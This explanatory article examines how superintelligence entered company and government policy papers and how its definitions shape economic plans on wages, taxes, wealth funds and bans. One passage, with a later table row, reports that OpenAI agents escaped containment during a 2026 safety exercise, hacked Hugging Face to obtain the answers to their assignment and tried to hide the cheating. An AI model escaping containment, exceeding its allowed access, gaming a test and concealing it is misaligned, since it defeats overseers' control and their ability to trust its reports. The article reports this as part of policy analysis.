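# Superintelligence as a planning assumption in company and government policy, and the economics of a world after AGI

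## What superintelligence is and how it entered policy papers

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the smartest humans in most or all domains. For decades, mainly philosophers and AI researchers used the word. Since 2025, and especially in 2026, AI companies and some governments have used it in policy papers on taxes, work and public spending, and some of those papers assume superintelligence will arrive. Economists study much the same prospect under the name "post-AGI economics", which covers how production, wages, ownership and taxation would work once machines can do most or all paid work.

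### AI, AGI and superintelligence

The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition in US law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. This includes both spam filters and the most capable chatbots.

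Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work at human level. There is no agreed definition. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists about twenty, which vary widely in what they require. One requires only that a system reason across a wide range of domains, much as a human mind does, while another requires it to solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve. A definition of the related term "human-level AI" uses an "employment test", which a machine passes if it could completely automate economically important jobs. Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. This matters a lot to economists, because a machine that can keep accounts but cannot lay bricks would not replace bricklayers.

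Superintelligence lies beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describing it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Hyper intelligence*, a page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, explains that the words "virtually all" exclude systems that beat humans only at a bounded set of tasks. AlphaGo Zero was such a system because it could only play the board game Go. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *Viewpoint*, a 2025 commentary in Insurance Journal, says it soon dominated the best programs trained on human games, using moves that people had rarely or never considered.

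Sixteen years before the book, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had set a more demanding standard, defining superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields. Social skills, wisdom and creative work in science all counted among them. The definition left open what the intellect was made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and did not require it to be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. Both achieve things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

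Neither version of the definition includes a test for superintelligence. Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks and with exams designed for people. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews the doubts about both methods. For example, passing a bar exam may reveal little about a machine. Two planners can therefore accept Bostrom's wording and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

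### How the word reached policy papers

The path into policy was short, and most of it lies within two years.

- Until the early 2020s, superintelligence was chiefly a term of philosophy and AI research, and many people outside those fields regarded it as speculative.
- In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published OpenAI's *AI in America*, an economic blueprint that contains neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI" and refers to "frontier models" and "the Intelligence Age".
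- On 23 July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan, and eight days later the commentator in Insurance Journal faulted it for not addressing AGI or superintelligence.
- On 6 April 2026 OpenAI released a paper of policy ideas, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it presented as a response to the move toward superintelligence.
- On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", a new name for whatever the law already defined as AI.

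OpenAI published the two papers fifteen months apart. The first covered existing products, since OpenAI used "frontier models" to mean the large language models then leading on capability benchmarks. The second concerns a technology that did not exist at the time, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) pointed out on the day the paper was released.

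The September order, by contrast, changed a name but not the legal definition, so the capitalised term "Super Intelligence" in a federal document covers even spam filters. Counting how often the words appear in US government papers after that date therefore doesn't show whether officials expect anything like Bostrom's superintelligence. To judge that, a reader has to look at how a paper uses the idea in its argument.

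### Forecast, scenario and working assumption

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. A scenario describes one of several possible futures, often without a probability. A working assumption is a premise that planners take as given so they can proceed.

The pension office of an imaginary country is preparing its budget for 2040. It collects 20% of all wages and expects wages to total 1,000 billion, which would bring in the 200 billion it has promised pensioners. Someone then suggests that by 2040 machines may have taken over so much work that total wages are only half what the office expects, which would cut contributions to 100 billion.

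If the office treats this possibility as a forecast, its actuaries might put the chance at 30%. Expected income is then 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 billion, and the office looks for another 30 billion. If the office treats it as a scenario, it draws up one budget with an income of 200 billion and another with 100 billion, and checks which pension rules would work under both. If the office adopts it as a working assumption, it writes a single budget with an income of 100 billion and asks parliament for a new tax to raise the rest. The request to parliament therefore ranges from nothing to 100 billion, depending on how the office treats the same facts.

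These approaches also go wrong in different ways. A forecast is wrong if the predicted event doesn't happen. Bostrom's 1998 paper made a forecast when it argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. A set of scenarios can fail by omitting the future that arrives, though events don't refute any single scenario the way they refute a forecast. People can adopt a working assumption without believing it, as they do in a fire drill when nobody expects a fire that day, but acting on an assumption that turns out wrong wastes resources. In the pension example, taxpayers would have paid 100 billion to fill a gap that never opened. A planner has to weigh that loss against the harm of having no plan if the gap does open.

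OpenAI's publications contain examples of all three. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), the company forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It also described two scenarios, which it called schools of thought, and gave advice for both. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies, society has time to adapt and conventional policy tools should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, typical regulation achieves little, and AI companies have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. Five months later, OpenAI introduced its industrial policy paper by saying, "As we move toward superintelligence, incremental policy updates won't be enough." Superintelligence is a working assumption in that sentence, which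 gives no date, probability or alternative path.

Word choice can introduce such an assumption unintentionally. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that terms for systems that do not yet exist can carry a degree of technological determinism, the idea that a technology is coming whatever people choose. Debate then moves from whether anyone should build the system to how society should cope with it. The review also gives reasons to use the terms. Many leading AI companies openly pursue such systems, and voters, including those who doubt the companies will succeed, must be able to discuss that goal to hold the companies to account for it. Ordinary risk management also deals with events that may never happen. These reasons support treating superintelligence as a scenario more clearly than as a working assumption. Planners who use several scenarios can include one in which governments slow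 or stop development, which planners who assume superintelligence have already set aside. OpenAI did leave room for that possibility in its November 2025 text, which said that safety research could inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow down.

### The economic terms, in one small economy

Whether the pension office would lose half its income depends on how machines affect wages. Economists use a few terms to discuss this, and a very small example economy is enough to explain them.

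Suppose 100 workers with 50 ovens produce only bread, 1,000 loaves a day. The average is 10 loaves per worker, but one extra worker would add only about 6, because they would have to share ovens already in use. The output that one more worker adds, here 6 loaves, is called the marginal product of labour. Where employers compete for staff, the wage settles close to this amount. An employer who paid this worker 7 loaves would lose money, and one who offered 4 would lose the worker to a rival offering 5.

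All 100 workers then earn 6 loaves each, or 600 in total. The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is 60%. The other 400 loaves go to the people who own the ovens, so the capital share is 40%.

Now let the owners add five ovens, an increase of 10%, while the number of workers stays the same, and suppose output grows by 7%. To find out how much of that growth came from the ovens, economists multiply the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the result from the growth of output:

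7% − (0.6 × 0%) − (0.4 × 10%) = 3%

The remaining 3% is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). It covers anything that gets more bread out of the same workers and ovens, such as a better recipe or shift plan. Economic forecasters usually model AI as a little extra TFP growth each year.

That treatment leaves open how AI affects the workers themselves. If software planned every batch for the original 50 ovens, one more worker would add 8 loaves, and total output would rise to 1,600. The software would complement the workers by raising the value of what they contribute, so their wage would rise to 8 loaves. But the labour share would fall from 60% to 50%, because the owners' income would double from 400 loaves to 800. A falling labour share therefore does not by itself mean that workers are worse off.

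The next example is a robot that does everything a baker does and rents for 3 loaves a day. Because the robot is a substitute for the baker, no owner will pay a person more than 3 loaves for the same job, so the wage drops by half. Owners keep renting robots until the last one adds only 3 loaves. In the textbook Cobb–Douglas formula, output here is proportional to labour^0.6 × ovens^0.4, with robots and people both counted as labour. The owners then stop at about 466 robots, and output reaches about 2,830 loaves. That is nearly three times the earlier output, but the workers' total pay has fallen to 300 loaves. More ovens would not raise their pay as long as anyone can rent another robot for 3 loaves.

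| | Loaves a day | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labour share | Capital share | Yield of a 20% levy on wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and ovens only | 1,000 | 6 | 600 | 60% | 40% | 120 |
| With planning software (complement) | 1,600 | 8 | 800 | 50% | 50% | 160 |
| With robot bakers (substitute) | about 2,830 | 3 | 300 | about 11% | about 89% | 60 |

The last column illustrates the pension office's problem. With robot bakers, the office's income halves while the economy almost triples, so the office can't pay the pensions even though the country can easily afford them. With planning software, the same levy brings in more than before. Real technologies tend to have both effects. A translation program, for example, may replace a junior translator and make a senior editor more productive.

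Bostrom's definition describes ability but not price, so it does not settle which effect would dominate. In the bakery example, the wage fell to 3 loaves because robots rented for 3 loaves. If they had rented for 20, owners would not have used them, no matter how well they baked.

Any plan that assumes superintelligence raises three questions. The first is what the assumption commits the plan to, such as a new tax now, a reserve, or rules that take effect only if wages fall. The second is how likely the assumption is to come true soon, for example in time for a 2040 budget. The third is who gains and who loses if it does, which in the bakery example depends mostly on who owns the robots.

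## How the choice of definition shapes the plan

A ban, tax or safety test for superintelligence applies to whatever the policy defines as superintelligence. A wide definition can cover software that offices already use, while a very narrow one may never cover anything. Recent plans differ a great deal in how widely they define the term.

OpenAI gave its definition in its April 2026 industrial policy paper, and The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes that definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) had already proposed a national security plan of deterring rival states, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he considers such a system likely if AI capabilities keep rising with computing power for only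 another year or two.

Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, want to ban artificial superintelligence. They summarised their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in early September 2026, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it in slightly different words when they unveiled it on 23 September. Six days later, the White House renamed AI “Super Intelligence” in its order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains the order's definition in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

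| Source | Working definition | Which humans are the yardstick | How many domains | Physical work | Cost and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as quoted by The Decoder | Outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them | The smartest, with AI to help | Not stated | Not stated | Neither |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, abstract | "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" | Not stated | Nearly all | Left out | Neither |
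| Hendrycks and colleagues, executive summary | Surpasses humans in "nearly every domain" | Not stated | Nearly all | Depends on what a domain is | Neither |
| Amodei | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Geniuses | "Country" suggests many | "Datacenter" suggests none | "Country" suggests many copies working on their own; no cost |
| Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds human cognition, or could easily be modified to; or could disempower humanity | Not stated | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Left out | No cost; ability to plan and carry out a takeover |
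| Roll Call on the same bill | Exceeds human cognition across domains, or is capable of destroying humanity | Not stated | "Across domains" | Left out | Neither |
| US order, as explained by Wiley | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set | None | One is enough | Allowed, not required | Neither |

### Which humans, and at what

All of these definitions except the one in the US order compare machines with people. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers favour this kind of definition more than AI researchers do. Researchers more often describe what a system does technically. Comparing machines with people is difficult because people vary so much.

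Suppose an average adult scores 50 out of 100 on an exam covering many subjects, and the smartest human scores 95 alone and 98 with AI. A machine would need 96 to beat the smartest human and 99 to meet OpenAI's definition, but 60 would exceed human performance if "human" means an average adult. Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary whom they mean, so a regulator could use that meaning, and a developer could then break the law with a machine that scores 39 points below OpenAI's standard.

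The word "match" in the summary also extends the ban to AGI. Roll Call described a ban on systems that exceed people, which might leave AGI legal. It is unclear whether the sponsors changed the text between the two dates or the reporter paraphrased it.

Whether superintelligence has arrived also depends on how many domains the definition requires. Rediff (2025) reported that by November 2025 some systems could already outperform the smartest humans at some of the most challenging intellectual tasks, so if one domain is enough, superintelligence had arrived by then. OpenAI's wording gives no number. Even a definition that gives one is ambiguous, because mathematics can count as one domain or be split into a dozen, including algebra, geometry and probability. The phrase "domains or tasks" in the summary of the bill lowers the threshold further, since a machine could perform a broad range of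 tasks within mathematics alone.

None of the definitions requires a machine to lift or build anything. That hardly matters for a plan about cyberattacks, but it matters to the imaginary pension office, which collects 20% of 1,000 billion in wages. Suppose 400 billion of those wages go to people who work mainly with their hands. A superintelligence without a body could directly take over only the work that earns the other 600 billion. If manual workers' wages held steady, the office would still collect at least 80 billion of its 200 billion in contributions. But those wages might fall if former office workers looked for building jobs, and the office could then collect less.

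None of the definitions in the table includes cost, and only two hint at autonomy. Another US Senate bill does include autonomy in its definition. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a testing programme for advanced AI that would look for systems able to operate autonomously for long periods. On cost, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its AI is, but their definition covers only capability. A country could have a system that meets this definition but only enough chips to run it for an hour a day, and its economy would change little.

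### What "even when AI assists them" assumes

*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported OpenAI's definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. This leaves out the last clause, which contains most of the definition's economic meaning.

Take an accountant who answers 20 difficult tax questions a day and gets 14 right. An AI system working alone gets 90 out of every 100 right. The accountant now reviews the AI's answers instead, and in each batch of 100 changes eight of them. If six of the changes correct mistakes and two spoil good answers, the pair gets 94 right. The accountant's contribution is the pair's result minus what the AI would have managed alone:

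94 − 90 = +4

Reviewing is quicker than answering, so suppose the accountant can review 500 answers a day. A day's work then adds 20 correct answers, compared with 14 before. The AI has made the accountant's time more valuable, so the AI and the accountant are complements.

If the accountant instead corrects two answers and spoils six, the pair gets 86 right, and the accountant's contribution is 86 − 90 = −4. OpenAI's clause describes this second case, in which AI alone beats a person working with AI. An employer who wants correct answers should then let the AI work alone. If the AI alone and the pair get the same number right, the contribution is zero. In either case, the person and the AI are no longer complements at that task.

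However, a sensible accountant need never do worse than the AI, because they can always hand in its answers unchanged. The AI can outperform assisted people only if they overrule it when they shouldn't, spend time or money on checking that adds nothing, or get help from a weaker AI. The definition does not specify which AI helps them. Suppose the accountant gets 85 answers right with help from last year's model. This year's model, at 90, has outperformed an assisted human, but the same accountant might still reach 94 using this year's model. A plan that relies on the assumption that people will contribute nothing needs the stricter reading, in which the smartest people do worse than the newest AI even when they can use it.

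Even on that reading, two conclusions that people often draw do not follow.

The first is that the AI would be cheaper. Suppose a client values an AI system's legal opinion at 1,000 and it costs 900, while a lawyer using older software charges 300 for an opinion the client values at 800. The client gains 100 from the AI's opinion and 500 from the lawyer's, so the client hires the lawyer even though the AI's opinion is better. The AI's price may well fall, but that depends on chips, electricity and competition.

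The second is that people would have no useful work left. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed why two countries can gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The gain depends on what each gives up to produce a good, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of machine time produces either 10 engineering reports or 20 tax returns, and an hour of a person's time produces either a tenth of a report or one tax return. The machine is better at both, but it gives up half a report for each tax return, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report.

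Suppose an economy has 100 machine hours and 1,000 human hours, and needs 1,000 tax returns. If machines do the returns, they spend 50 hours on them and write 500 reports in the other 50, while people write 100, for a total of 600. If people do the returns, the machines can spend all 100 hours on reports and write 1,000. The economy gets 400 more reports when people do the work at which their disadvantage is smaller. This gain would remain even if OpenAI's clause were true of both tasks, because people do the returns on their own and have no part in the machines' reports.

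What people can earn in this example depends on machine time being scarce. If an hour of human work saves one twentieth of a machine hour, nobody will pay more for it than that machine time costs. When a machine hour rents for 400, a person can earn up to 20 an hour. If the rent falls to 20, they can earn at most 1. Comparative advantage leaves people with something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

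The comparison may also not apply to some work. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Someone who wants a human nurse, or buys a ticket to hear a particular singer, is paying partly for the person, so a better machine is a different product. He offers this as an observation about human nature, which leaves open how much of people's spending works this way.

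### One hypothetical system under every definition

A hypothetical system can prove famous theorems that the best mathematicians could not prove, even with help from the best AI. It does about as well as a skilled person on short office tasks in many other fields. It fails at some long, open-ended work, such as running a research group for two years, and it cannot operate a robot reliably.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What would follow |
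|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes in mathematics; no if it must win in most domains | If yes, the argument for new taxes on capital and automated labour applies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Nothing automatic, though rival states may already have reacted to the project |
| Amodei | Only in part | Safety tests before release, which Amodei wants for frontier models anyway |
| Sanders and Casar | Yes, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks | A ban |
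| Roll Call on the same bill | Probably not | No ban under the main definition, but perhaps one under the list of warning signs |
| US order | Yes | A new label |

A system that matches skilled people in many fields and exceeds them in one would be illegal if the ban says "match or exceed", but probably legal if it says "exceeds". The sponsors would also ban any AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions.

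That list might cover much weaker systems. In 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If that counts as an ability to deceive humans, the ban would cover AI that already exists.

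In Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the doubt comes from the word "nearly". A system that fails at some long projects could still be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but it is hard to call a system "vastly better" if it only matches a skilled office worker. Their main policy does not depend on the answer. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, so a government would have to judge an unfinished project by its size and apparent purpose, before anyone could test the system against the definition.

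If engineers taught the system to run robots, almost none of the answers in the table would change, even though bricklayers and the pension office would have much more to worry about. If it learned to manage long, open-ended projects better than people do, it would come much closer to meeting the definitions of OpenAI, Amodei, and Hendrycks and colleagues, but it still couldn't do physical work such as bricklaying. A government worried mainly about lost wages could therefore know that a system met all of these definitions and still not know how many jobs were at risk.

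### Vague or exact

There are good reasons to leave a definition loose. Lawmakers who want to act early have to choose their terms before they know what the technology will do, and an exact term can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective, according to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*.

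OpenAI's definition has no such number to update. Its standard rises as AI improves, because the smartest humans can get more help from it. A loose definition is also harder to evade. A developer facing a fixed score can stop one point below it, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar include systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify.

Amodei describes, from a company's point of view, the risk of writing exact rules too soon. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding tests, with power to block a release.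 The example supports early action more than vague definitions, because a duty to disclose does not depend on anyone recognising superintelligence.

If the definition of superintelligence is vague, nobody can tell when it has been reached. Press coverage of OpenAI's paper is already inconsistent on this point. IET's *OpenAI calls for four day working week with full pay* reported OpenAI as claiming that AI systems can outperform the smartest humans now, while Bloomberg Government wrote of software that does not yet exist. OpenAI described the transition as "already underway", as The Decoder reported, and pointed out that AI had moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them hours. But the length of the tasks AI can do doesn't show whether it meets the definition, which depends on who does them better. A system could finish a month-long project and still do it worse than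 a good team with AI.

Without a test for whether superintelligence has arrived, it is hard to hold anyone to account. A company could tell investors that superintelligence is close and tell regulators that it is far off, and neither could prove the company wrong. A clear definition matters more in criminal law, because researchers need to know what is illegal, and the Sanders–Casar bill carries up to 20 years in prison. If a statute doesn't define a term, courts in many countries use its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean.

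The US order makes that ordinary meaning harder to pin down. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns that organisations now have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the words for something it would make a crime to build, but on a federal form they could mean a spam filter.

A loose definition of superintelligence does little harm in a discussion paper, and OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". Once a tax or a prison sentence depends on the definition, the plan needs a criterion that people can measure, which doesn't have to be superintelligence. In OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, cash payments and training expand when disruption from AI exceeds "defined thresholds", and audits apply to a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks.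 Officials could run both schemes without deciding whether a machine was superintelligent, although the list does not yet give figures for the thresholds.

Measuring effects works better for policies that can respond after the effects appear, such as paying out more in benefits once unemployment rises. A ban on AI systems capable of overthrowing a government has to be enforced before one can act, so the government would need a test of what a system can do, agreed before anyone builds such a system.

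## How AI companies argue from superintelligence to policy

OpenAI's industrial policy paper of April 2026 opens with superintelligence, then makes twenty proposals, most of which would make sense without it. Two months later, Amodei based his case instead on the claim that AI advances faster than Congress can legislate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each went further and called for limits on AI development itself.

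### OpenAI's comparison with the New Deal

OpenAI's argument has four steps. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the passages that contain most of it.

1. The transition to superintelligence has begun. OpenAI expects AI to progress from tasks that take hours to projects that take a month, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*.
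2. Earlier technological transitions made people richer in the end, but only "proactive political choices" spread the gains. OpenAI's examples are the Progressive Era, a period of American reform around 1900, and the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s. They brought labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education.
3. Superintelligence will reshape work and production so deeply that it requires "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy". Updates to existing policies won't be enough.
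4. Markets should usually work on their own, but governments should step in when a new technology creates risks and opportunities that existing institutions can't manage.

According to OpenAI, electricity, the combustion engine and mass production required reform on the scale of the New Deal. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity could therefore want large reforms without expecting superintelligence. The history does not support OpenAI's further claim that the reforms must be larger this time, which depends on superintelligence.

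The New Deal also came late. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, and Congress passed the Social Security Act and the National Labor Relations Act in 1935, after unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce. Few economists blame electricity for that unemployment. By 1935 lawmakers could at least see who needed help. OpenAI wants today's lawmakers to act before the harm appears, which could spare people years of hardship but means designing programmes for problems nobody has observed yet.

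OpenAI's case is also conditional, because it grants that markets work well "in normal times". If existing institutions turn out to cope with AI, OpenAI's reasoning supports leaving markets alone.

OpenAI draws three principles from this argument: share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and "democratize access and agency". On access, it says some systems may need controls for safety, and that taking part in the economy should depend on access to useful, affordable AI, not to the most powerful models. A company could follow that principle while keeping its best system to itself. If most of the profit came from that system, cheap access to weaker ones would not distribute that profit, so people would also need a claim on it.

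### Which of the twenty proposals need superintelligence

OpenAI put eleven proposals under "Building an Open Economy" and nine under "Building a Resilient Society". It did not sort them by how much they depend on superintelligence, but its short descriptions in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* give enough detail to do so. The first eleven rows of the table are the economic proposals.

| Proposal | Worth doing without superintelligence? | Reason |
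|---|---|---|
| A formal say for workers in how employers use AI | Yes | Employers already use AI |
| Shared tools and finance for AI-based start-ups | Yes | Lower overheads help any new firm |
| Affordable access to AI for everyone | Yes | AI is already useful |
| Taxes that rely more on capital and AI-driven gains | If wages lose ground | Steady wages would sustain today's tax base |
| Public wealth fund | On a small scale | Payments stay small unless capital income grows a lot |
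| Faster expansion of the electricity grid | Yes | Data centres already need power |
| Higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours from productivity gains | Yes | Any productivity gain can pay for them |
| Safety nets that expand automatically | Yes | The extra spending starts only if disruption does |
| Benefits that follow workers between jobs | Yes | People already change jobs |
| More jobs in care, education and community services | On a small scale | Only mass displacement would call for a mass move into these jobs |
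| AI-enabled research laboratories in many places | Yes | AI already speeds up research |
| Tools against misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Yes | Attackers already use AI |
| Ways to verify what AI produced or did | Yes | Convincing fakes already exist |
| Audits of a few highly capable models | If some models threaten national security | One dangerous skill would be enough |
| Plans for containing dangerous systems | Yes | AI agents escaped a test in 2026 |
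| Company structures that serve the public interest | Yes | AI companies already affect the public |
| Limits on how governments use AI | Yes | Governments already use AI |
| Public input into the design of AI | Yes | A billion people use ChatGPT |
| Reporting of failures and near misses | Yes | Failures already happen |
| An international network of AI institutes | Yes | AI products already cross borders |

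Sixteen of the twenty proposals clearly hold up without superintelligence, and the other four don't strictly need it either. The case for taxing capital more, for example, depends on what happens to wages. Wages could fall without superintelligence if AI of ordinary ability is cheap, or hold up despite superintelligence if it costs too much to use.

The wealth fund depends on income from capital. Suppose a public fund in the bakery economy owns a tenth of all the capital and divides its income equally among the 100 workers. With only workers and ovens, capital earns 400 loaves a day, so each worker gets 0.4 loaves from the fund on top of a wage of 6. With robot bakers, capital earns about 2,530 loaves a day, so each worker gets about 2.5 from the fund, nearly as much as the wage of 3. This increase requires only robots that bake as well as a person and rent for 3 loaves.

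Superintelligence therefore matters more to the size of these programmes than to which programmes are chosen, but OpenAI gives little guidance on size. It still has not set figures for the thresholds for its safety nets, and Gardels points out that it did not specify how to finance the wealth fund, though Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual levy on large companies, payable in shares.

Several proposals also look like the incremental updates that OpenAI considers insufficient. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI wants incentives for firms to retain and retrain workers, similar to existing tax credits for research, and government help with financing for utilities. A legislator could support both without expecting superintelligence.

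### Responses and grants

OpenAI invited people to challenge the ideas as well as build on them. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. It also accepted applications for research grants from 12 May to 28 June. Its call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), repeated the premise that "incremental policy reforms won't be enough" as the world moves toward superintelligence.

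The winners treat that premise more cautiously. On 17 August OpenAI chose 14 projects, nine on economic opportunity and five on resilience. Its announcement, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), does not use the word "superintelligence". A joint commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two Washington think tanks, will write low-, moderate- and high-disruption scenarios and work out which observable signs should prompt which policies. The Windfall Trust will run working groups in several countries, also using different AI scenarios. Both projects can therefore examine futures that the April paper leaves out.

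Other grants fund work on unfinished parts of the April list. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could shift public revenue between wages, profits and capital gains. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an occupation changes broadly. The Institute for Security and Technology will look for measurable signs that AI systems are modifying themselves without control, and work out rules for when companies and governments should respond.

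Semafor noted that the recipients come from across the political spectrum, which makes it harder to dismiss them as simply echoing OpenAI's views. OpenAI still chose the projects and pays for them. The 14 projects share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. They run for six months and their results are due in 2027, so they have not yet tested any of the twenty ideas.

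### Amodei on the speed of Congress

OpenAI's announcement of the April paper left the date of superintelligence open, but in June Amodei based *Policy on the AI Exponential* on his forecast that a "country of geniuses" could be only a year or two away. Congress, by comparison, can take several years to act. The forecast rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. More than a decade of evidence supports this pattern. Amodei writes that four years earlier, AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

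A bill introduced in June 2026 that takes three years to pass would become law in June 2029, one to two years after the date Amodei has in mind. If such systems arrive only in 2036, the law would be seven years early, and legislators would have had to guess at dangers that nobody could yet test for. Both mistakes do harm, so the argument for hurrying depends heavily on the forecast.

Amodei acknowledges the risk of legislating early. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. At first, Anthropic supported only disclosure laws and measures that kept options open, such as controls on chip exports and the collection of data on jobs.

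His case for going further rests largely on what AI can already do. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view showed AI to be a real threat to cybersecurity, and he thinks biological risks may follow soon. He would base the binding tests on those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for aircraft, and let the US government block a model before release or withdraw it afterward. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, or never, could support these measures because of the cybersecurity threat alone.

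An agency modeled on the FAA would also partly solve the problem of speed, because once Congress had created it, it could revise its tests without a new law. The problem of information would remain, since the agency would still have to know what to test for.

Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement and a legislative proposal on testing, and said it would spend substantial money supporting both. Amodei also wants governments to rethink macroeconomics and tax policy. His safety proposals can start with existing models, but the need for a new tax system depends much more on whether his forecast comes true.

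### Limits on how smart AI may become

By early October, people from AI companies, non-profits and government were debating whether to cap the intelligence of AI models. Newton (2026) reported on the debate from a Berkeley conference in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

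OpenAI has called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's reasoning that AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its developers have aligned it perfectly with human wishes.

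The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. To measure how far models have advanced, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The score comes from the probabilities *p* that the model gave to each of the *n* pieces of text that actually came next:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

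If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. It would get the same score if it picked each word from four equally likely ones. A better model has a lower score.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure a week earlier, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies. This is partly because models divide text differently. One model might treat a long word as one piece with a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two pieces and gives each 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model's perplexity is 16 and the second's is 4. Pachocki also conceded that the score misses what models gain from reasoning step by step before answering. Faisal adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them on its own internal code.

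Perplexity isn't scaled to human ability either, so a government couldn't tell from a score of 3 how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion. Because the proposed limit is "relative to people", someone would have to work out how to convert perplexity into those terms before it could serve as a legal limit.

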